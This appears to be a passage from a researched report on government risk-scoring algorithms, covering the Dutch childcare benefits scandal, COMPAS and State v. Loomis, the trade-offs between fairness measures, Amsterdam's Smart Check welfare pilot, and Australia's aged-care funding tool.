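The official who checked a high-scoring application could not see which features had produced the score, as the tax authority confirmed to the regulator in writing. An official who knows only that a case is high-risk has reason to look for problems but cannot judge whether the suspicion makes sense.

Amnesty's term "black box" fairly describes what officials could see of the model, but the model was simple enough to explain. Its scorecard listed a few dozen features and their points, and the regulator obtained eight scorecards covering March 2016 to April 2019. The authority could have shown officials which features counted in each case. The scorecard would not have explained why training gave a feature its points, but a parent who learned that her citizenship had counted against her would have had grounds for a complaint.

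When parents asked what was wrong with their application or which document was missing, the authority consistently refused to tell them. The official who had checked the file knew what was missing, so the refusal cannot be blamed on the software.

The tax authority also misled the regulator. In July 2017 it said that nationality played no part in selecting parents for extra checks, and that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. In April 2019 the head of the benefits division admitted that these statements had been incorrect or incomplete. In January 2020 the benefits system still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit.

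### Resignation, fines and compensation

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh, but the affair became a national scandal only the following year. A parliamentary committee began work in July 2020 and reported in December that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. It also admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation.

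The ministers stayed on as caretakers. In late 2021, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Computable reports that the regulator addressed the fine to Wopke Hoekstra, who was still finance minister and therefore responsible for the authority. He was liable only as minister, so the state paid. In April 2022, the regulator imposed another fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

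Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. As with Robodebt, the state paid for the harm, but the individuals who had caused it were not criminally punished. Dutch ministers did resign over the affair, but their collective resignation did little to show what each of them had done.

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward had received at least that amount, and the government had announced payments for about 70,000 children. Poor cooperation between agencies, changing political demands and a complicated procedure slowed compensation, and some parents were told to expect to wait years. In 2026 the state commission wrote that compensating people harmed by government profiling can cost billions of euros.

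### The call to stop profiling

The scandal was one reason for setting up the state commission in 2022. In May 2026 the commission called on the government to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling, and to check people at random or check everyone instead. It argued that government profiling often leads to discrimination and that agencies frequently have no evidence that it works. Profiling may even reduce compliance, because people who do not fit the profile can expect fewer checks and take more risks.

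The commission's other main example is DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Its checks on students who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents mostly targeted those with a migration background. The government apologised, refunded the fines and paid damages, according to Punt's *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude, adviseert staatscommissie* (2026). The commission found that DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives to its algorithm.

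Random checks find fewer errors than targeted ones if error rates really differ between groups. Suppose the error rate were 10 per cent in group A and 6 per cent in group B. An agency that spent all 2,500 checks on group A would find 250 errors, while one that divided them equally would find 200. The commission accepts that many people regard random checks as less efficient, but it thinks they are fairer, are easier to explain and reduce the risk of having to pay large sums in compensation.

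If the government keeps profiling, the commission wants it to show publicly that each use is necessary and proportionate, and to test beforehand for direct and indirect discrimination. (Years before this report, Amsterdam had already tried to remove the bias from its own welfare-fraud model, Smart Check.) The commission also wants a central supervisor to oversee profiling across agencies, because each agency may consider its own profile proportionate without noticing that several others are checking the same people.

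Such a supervisor would need more staff and better information than the regulator has had. A broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy found in 2024 that the regulator was short of staff. The government has a public register of algorithms, but registration is often voluntary and agencies classify their own systems. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme cites a 2025 study that criticised agencies for rating only 13 of 370 algorithms as high-risk.

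In June 2026 the commission repeated its call in its final report, and Beckerman (2026), in *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked the government to carry out the recommendations. The interior minister sent the profiling report to the Senate on 10 July (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). The government postponed its response, saying it would address this report and the final one together. DUO is developing a new system to detect misuse of the student grant, and the education minister has promised an independent check before DUO uses it.

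## COMPAS and State v. Loomis: a secret risk score in criminal sentencing

The Dutch risk score selected families for investigation, while American judges receive risk scores when deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial or send a convicted person to prison. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), developed by the private company Northpointe, now Equivant. Eric Loomis argued that a judge should not have used a score whose formula was secret, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The same year, journalists studying a Florida county found that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones.

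### What COMPAS predicts

To estimate the risk that someone will commit another crime, COMPAS compares them with people who have a similar history. The information comes from the person's criminal file and an interview. ProPublica, the news organisation that did the Florida study, counted 137 questions used to produce the full set of scores. According to Northpointe's guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, and only to a limited extent on facts that can change, such as drug use. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula also includes education and employment, but it treats the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

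A COMPAS report in Wisconsin uses bars on a scale from 1 to 10 to show the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of a violent crime. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scale ranks people against a comparison group, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. A person with no violent offences can still get a medium or high score for violence if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age and have failed on supervision.

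### How the score reached the judge

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement let the judge consider them at sentencing.

The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report on Loomis, which came with his COMPAS results attached. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three bars. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless asked Horne to use them in sentencing. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's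 record on supervision and the risk assessment. He also treated the shooting as a serious aggravating factor. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that judges did not know how COMPAS compared a defendant with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused the request. He said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it.

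### The Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning

Defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and earlier courts had ruled against sentences based on reports that the defendant could not see. Loomis argued that his case was similar because he could not check a score without knowing how the software weighed the facts. The court disagreed because Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. One answer listed 12 earlier arrests, which he could have disputed if the number was wrong. He could also have used other evidence to argue that the score was inaccurate.

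Loomis also objected that COMPAS relies on data about groups, whereas a sentence should fit the individual. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score alone decided the sentence, but thought a judge could weigh the score alongside other evidence. His last objection was that the software used gender. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said it counted being male as a risk factor, and the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. The court approved the use of gender without knowing who was right, because the way COMPAS calculated its scores was a trade secret.

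The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. These limits are hard to apply, because deciding that someone is too dangerous for probation often means deciding to imprison them.

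Any background report that includes a COMPAS score must now warn the judge in writing that the company keeps the weights secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. The report must also state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population and that it was not developed for sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer had made this last point himself.

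### Whether the warnings answer the objection

Loomis wanted to challenge the formula, and a warning that it is secret does not let him do that. If the software gave too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, he could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he could not argue that they should have counted for less. The judge also can't tell from the warning how far to discount the score, and a cautious judge might discount one that was accurate.

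A validation study would be more useful than a warning. If researchers had followed people in Wisconsin and counted how many reoffended at each score, a judge would have known how well the score predicted reoffending without seeing the formula. New York had done such a study and found the accuracy satisfactory. In California, reviewers could not recommend COMPAS in 2007, but a 2010 study found that the general score met the usual standard of accuracy and the violence score did not. Even a good study would not reveal a mistake in Loomis's own score. To find one, an expert bound to confidentiality would have to inspect the formula and repeat the calculation.

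Horne had not seen most of these warnings when he sentenced Loomis. The court excused this because it believed he had given the score little or no weight. That may be true, since he had other grounds for a long sentence, but the main evidence for it is his own statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence. It is also doubtful that the score corroborated anything, since it was based largely on the criminal history Horne had already considered.

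Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they used it. She also admitted that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS" had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the ruling failed to protect defendants' rights. On the secrecy objection this criticism is right, because the ruling left Loomis no better able to question the formula than before. (Some other jurisdictions give people a right to an explanation.)

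### ProPublica's test in Broward County

Two months before the ruling, ProPublica published its study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where officials used the score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people through a public records request and kept the 11,757 from the pretrial stage. ProPublica then matched names and dates of birth to criminal records to find out who had been arrested for a new crime within two years. It found matching errors in 3.75 per cent of a sample of 400 cases.

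For their main comparison, they used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up and treated any medium or high score as a flag. These are their results for black and white defendants, with the base rates worked out from their counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
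| Not flagged, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

Both kinds of error therefore favoured white defendants, who were less likely than black defendants to be wrongly flagged and more likely to be rated low-risk when they did reoffend. The gap in false positives remained when Larson and colleagues counted only high scores as flags, and not medium ones, with rates of 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones.

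Northpointe replied that flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, which the last row of the table also shows. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed it for most thresholds using ProPublica's data. She also found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again. Without calibration, a score of 7 would indicate a different risk for a black defendant than for a white one, giving a judge a reason to treat them differently.

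COMPAS was less well calibrated by gender. Among people with a high score, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Why the two measures conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers, but they measured different things. ProPublica measured the false positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score had flagged, while Northpointe measured the share of flagged people who reoffended. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score can be equally reliable for both by Northpointe's measure and still produce very different false positive rates.

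For example, suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, but 300 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups the score flags 60 per cent of reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend. In group A it flags 300 reoffenders, who make up 60 per cent of the 500 people it flags. The other 200 will not reoffend. Group A has 500 people who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent.

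In group B the score flags 300 people, of whom 180 will reoffend and 120 will not. The group has 700 people who will not reoffend, so about 17 per cent of them are wrongly flagged. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, although a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

Chouldechova gives the general formula. Let p be the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the false positive rate. Then:

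FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first fraction is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. The middle fraction is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, and multiplying by 1 − FNR counts only the reoffenders whom the score flags. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4, base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 give the false positive rates of 40 and 17 per cent in the example. If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups cannot also have the same FPR and the same FNR, unless every flagged person reoffends.

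Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a threshold. They required that scores be calibrated in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Equal base rates make this possible but do not guarantee it. If base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the same number can meet the conditions, but it is useless to a judge. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to judges who estimate risk themselves.

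Officials can still choose which measure to equalise, but every choice has a cost. Chouldechova calculated what would happen in Broward County if black defendants had the same false positive rate as white ones and flags remained equally reliable. The score would have to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent. She thinks it may be better to let the reliability of flags differ a little, for instance by using a higher threshold for black defendants. But then a judge would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. (Amsterdam faced similar choices when it tried to remove bias from its welfare model.)

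As with the Dutch benefit rules, the harm from unequal false positives depends largely on what officials do to the people who are flagged. If a flag leads to drug treatment or help finding work, a false positive may do little harm. But if a judge added two years to the sentence of every flagged defendant, the Broward rates imply that, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about five months longer than white defendants. Halving the extra penalty would halve that gap without any change to the score.

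### Rearrest as a proxy for crime

All these figures count arrests, because nobody has a complete record of crimes. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Many people recorded in the Broward data as not reoffending may have committed crimes without being caught.

As with the Dutch tax authority's selective checks, heavier policing of one group can raise its recorded base rate even if both groups offend equally often. A score calibrated on arrest records would rate that group as riskier and still pass Northpointe's test, because the test uses the same records.

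The Broward data cannot show how much of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing and how much from differences in offending. American risk tools leave race out of the formula, but *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2019), notes that the tools often include possible proxies for it, such as employment, education or housing. Even the number of earlier convictions may partly reflect how police and prosecutors treat different groups.

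### Whether scores improve judges' decisions

Judges who work without a score also predict who will reoffend, and they may do it badly. The strongest evidence for using algorithms comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied decisions to jail or release defendants in New York City before trial. Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The study therefore compared the additional defendants whom strict judges jailed with those an algorithm would have chosen from the defendants lenient judges released. With the algorithm's choices, the strict judges could have prevented the same amount of crime while jailing about half as many additional people.

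The researchers then estimated the effect of letting the algorithm rank every defendant. If it jailed as many people as the judges did, crime would fall by between 14.4 and 24.7 per cent. The city could instead jail between 18.5 and 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The lower figures rest on the worst-case assumption that every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. The simulations also suggested that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities. According to an earlier version of the study (2017), the gains arose partly because judges treated irrelevant details as informative.

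These gains assume that the algorithm makes the decision, but in practice a judge sees the score and decides. Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, the state wanted judges to send more low-risk people to alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative with those just above it, who were otherwise almost identical. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. So the scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

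Total imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that the tool rated young people as high-risk because they reoffend more often, while judges have traditionally been lenient with them because they seem less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. Judges have aims other than preventing crime, so a simulation that treats this leniency as a prediction error will exaggerate what an algorithm can achieve.

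Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores had no effect on racial disparities across Virginia as a whole, but disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. This was partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high score. In an experiment with invented cases, seeing a risk assessment reduced the likelihood that judges would choose prison for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 per cent, but raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 per cent, according to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*. The way judges use a score can therefore lead to unequal sentences even if the score is calibrated for every group.

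### Simpler models that people can read

Keeping the formula secret would be easier to defend if the formula made predictions much better. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people with no training predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly identical results, but they also found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The algorithms did especially well when participants were not told after each answer whether it was right, which is closer to a judge's position, and they also did better when there was more information about each defendant. Dressel and Farid's result is therefore weak evidence against statistical prediction in general, but it suggests that COMPAS's long questionnaire added little in the Broward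 data.

Cynthia Rudin, another computer scientist, argues that a model people can read can often predict as well as a secret one. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. *Psychological AI* describes a way to build such models, which is to select the useful features with machine learning and then round their weights to keep the formula simple.

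If Horne had used a formula like this, Loomis could have seen how many points his 12 arrests added and argued that they should count for less. He could also have seen what his gender contributed, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not determine. A readable model that predicts arrests is still affected by biased policing and still subject to the conflict between fairness measures, but judges, defendants and legislators can examine the formula when they argue about those problems.

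American courts still use COMPAS and similar tools to inform bail and sentencing decisions, and critics in 2025 still cited COMPAS as a leading example of algorithmic injustice. The published version of Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia study (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. The economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and concluded that at least 32 per cent of the judges did not weigh the likely costs and benefits consistently. Courthouse News reports that an algorithm might help these judges, but that the outcome would not necessarily be better.

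## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a careful attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam built a model that people could read and tested it for bias before relying on it. Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) selected welfare applications for investigation. Officials began designing it in 2019 and, with the childcare benefits scandal in mind, took more precautions than the authorities in the earlier cases. The first version was biased against foreigners. The city corrected it, but in a live pilot in 2023 the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, and the city abandoned the project.

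*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, points out that independent evaluations of working public-sector systems are scarce. Amsterdam made one possible by giving journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

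### What the city wanted and how it prepared

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy. He admits in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

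Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

*Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes how an employee reviewed a flagged application, starting with a checklist of six questions, including whether the three most important data points gave a clear sign that the claim was unlawful. The employee could then send the case to an enforcement specialist or drop the suspicion. Another official made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much, according to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register. Applicants could refuse to have Smart Check process their data, but nobody did.

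The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission (of which Çapkurt is vice-chair) and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. In late 2021 the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the project infringed fundamental rights and that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

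### How an explainable boosting machine works

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a learned model that works out a separate amount for each feature and adds the amounts up:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

Here b is a starting amount, x₁ is the value of one feature, such as the applicant's assets, and f₁ is a curve that turns this value into a positive or negative amount. The curves start flat. Training cycles through the features many times, slightly adjusting each one's curve in turn to reduce the model's remaining errors on past cases. Building a model from many small corrections is called boosting. Since each curve depends on only one feature, anyone can plot it and see how much a given value adds to the total. Some versions also add amounts for pairs of features, which need a two-dimensional chart. Finally, the formula 1/(1 + e^−total) converts the total into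 a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose an applicant's starting amount is 0. In this invented example, the number of addresses on her file adds 0.5, an earlier benefit adds 0.3, her assets subtract 0.4, and everything else cancels out. Her total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged scores above 0.56, so the city would look into her application. If her addresses had added only 0.1, her total would have been 0 and her score 0.50, which is below the threshold. An official could therefore tell her that the number of addresses on her file had put her score above the threshold. The Dutch tax officials and Loomis's judge could not have given this kind of explanation for their scores.

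Smart Check used 15 features, including assets, income, housing and earlier benefits or applications. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid likely proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

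### The first test and the bias it found

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Officials then re-examined the ones it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured bias as the percentage of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, whereas the false positive rate in the COMPAS dispute is a percentage of only those people in each group who did not have the predicted outcome.

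By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens. It also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women.

The model had no nationality feature, so the bias must have come through the features it did have. Plotting the model's curves would not have been enough to reveal this, because a curve shows how much having several addresses adds to a score, but not whether people with several addresses are more often foreign or how often the model is wrong about them. The city found the bias by counting errors in each group, which it could also have done with a secret or very complicated model. Making an explainable boosting machine fairer is a separate task from making it readable. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*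 (2025) treats fairness separately by adding it as a goal in training.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's bias.

This may help to explain the model's bias. If caseworkers investigated Dutch people on weaker grounds, more of the Dutch people in the training data would have done nothing wrong. A model trained on those files would learn to treat features common among non-Dutch people as signs of risk. The figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model fit this explanation. They imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch people in that data were worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. But a real difference in how often the two groups make errors would produce the same pattern.

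### How reweighting works

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, of whom 40 were worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, of whom 60 were. Each non-Western case worth investigating gets a weight of 0.83, and each of the other non-Western cases gets 1.25. These weights are swapped for the Western cases. Each group then counts as 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not, so using a feature merely because it is more common in one group doesn't improve the model's fit to the training data.

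This works without adding nationality to the model, because the weights affect only the training. They change the shape of the 15 curves, and the city then applies the same curves to everyone.

In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could continue "because it was fair".

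The reweighted model was fair only by the measure and for the groups the city had chosen. The city did not try to correct the bias against men. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

The choice of measure also mattered. In the original model, 39.6 per cent of flagged Dutch people were wrongly flagged, compared with 33.3 per cent of flagged non-Dutch people. By this measure, flags were less reliable for Dutch people, and correcting the bias on the city's preferred measure widened the gap. The city rejected the second measure because it thought that measure reflected the model's efficiency rather than the burden on vulnerable groups. That is a sensible reason in a country where officials had recently ruined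 foreign families. It is also a political one, since a data scientist can calculate how each measure affects each group but not which group the city should protect first.

Amsterdam's elected council had little part in that decision. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, learned of the project only in March 2023, after officials had worked on it for years. She felt they were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. In her view, whether profiling is justified and what counts as bias are political or ethical questions that cannot be settled with a checkbox.

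### The pilot

Between April and August 2023, the model scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408, about a quarter. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June.) This time an investigation could have real consequences. Both biases in the first version had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

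A correction can fail on new applicants partly because it balances the cases in the training data, which here were people whom officials had already decided to investigate. Most applicants never attract suspicion, and among them the features may relate differently to nationality and to errors, so a correction that suits the old files may be too strong or too weak. Applicants also change over time, as do the officials who decide whether a flag was justified.

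The high share of cases worth investigating in the training data probably also made the scores too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was therefore too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but might not have removed the new gap between Dutch and foreign applicants. The cause of that gap remains unclear.

Some of that reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 790 women and 790 men, and the model wrongly flagged 112 women and 92 men. The share of women wrongly flagged would be 22 per cent higher than the share of men. But even if the model wrongly flagged women and men at the same rate in the long run, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 13 per cent of the time. With the same proportions among 10,000 applicants, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Results for smaller groups, such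 as women with a non-Western nationality, are even less certain.

Accounts differ on whether the model was better than the caseworkers at finding errors. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. The City of Amsterdam, summarising its own evaluation, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Neither finding comes from comparing the two methods on the same applications, because the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot. The 20 per cent improvement in the internal tests is not good evidence of how the model performed with real applicants.

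### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the council agreed the following April to end the project. The official reason was that the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule it out, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to reduce the worst kinds. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve the model. More data would at least have shown whether the new biases were real, but the city would have had to collect that data from people who might face an investigation. Groot Wassink also said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that revealed "enormous bias".

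The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then went back to relying on caseworkers, whom it had found in testing to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Whether to build such a tool at all

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision, and that many of the objections to the model apply to them too. This is the best argument for the officials, because someone has to choose which applications to investigate, and the city could measure the model's bias, publish the result and try to correct it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, says nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam has promised a report on that bias, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

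The recipients' representatives did not claim that the caseworkers were fair. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory. Their objection was to the purpose of the system. In its letter of March 2022 the council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3 per cent, and argued that analysing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. At that rate, the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have included about 47 fraudulent ones. Even if the model had caught them all, almost nine in ten of the 408 people it flagged would not have been committing fraud. (The city was also looking for honest mistakes, so not all of those flags were wrong.)

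Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, urged it in November 2023 to stop using the algorithm. He argued that reweighting by nationality could still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He also thought the city had not shown the tool to be useful enough to justify the risk. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. That system would make mistakes too, but the people it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

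Berkers's argument is strong if the city must investigate roughly as many people as before and the only question is who selects them. It does not address the council's view that the city should trust recipients more and worry about the rising cost of living. The city could select people with less bias and still investigate too many of them.

The dispute over profiling welfare recipients has continued since the pilot. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit accepts such profiling under strict conditions. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, its advice on Rotterdam, the organisation's commission required that officials be able to explain a selection at every stage, and judged a more complex kind of boosting model unsuitable for that reason. Smart Check would have come much closer to meeting that requirement. Amnesty International would not accept even a readable model. In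 June 2026 it called for a ban on AI risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, arguing that data about people are never objective and that nobody can design a neutral profiling algorithm. Caseworkers' judgements are not neutral either, so this argument supports a ban on algorithms only if the alternative is better than the old screening, such as the random checks that the Dutch state commission recommended.

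## Officials who must follow the output, or usually do: aged care in Australia and immigration enforcement in Britain

In Amsterdam's pilot, an employee could review a flagged application and drop the suspicion. Since November 2025, a new Australian law has required officials who assess older people for home care to accept the funding level that an algorithm calculates from their answers. British immigration officials may reject their software's recommendations, but the software makes it easier to accept them. In both countries, an official is formally responsible for the decision.

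### How an assessor's answers become a funding level

Australia's Support at Home program pays for services such as cleaning, meals and gardening so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the applicant, for up to three hours if their needs are complex, and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). About 24 per cent of these assessments take place over the phone, according to evidence given to a Senate inquiry and reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

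The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests, which the assessor uses as needed. According to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an algorithm then processes the answers in three layers. The first identifies what the person can do. The second accounts for how well their needs are already being met, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and support.

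The result is one of eight funding levels, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). Funding ranges from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a mistake of one level can cost a person between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, Hindustan Times reports in *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A second algorithm puts the person in one of four priority categories: urgent, high, medium or standard. The category and approval date determine when the money arrives, according to the department's *Support at Home the new priority system and funding allocation* (2025).

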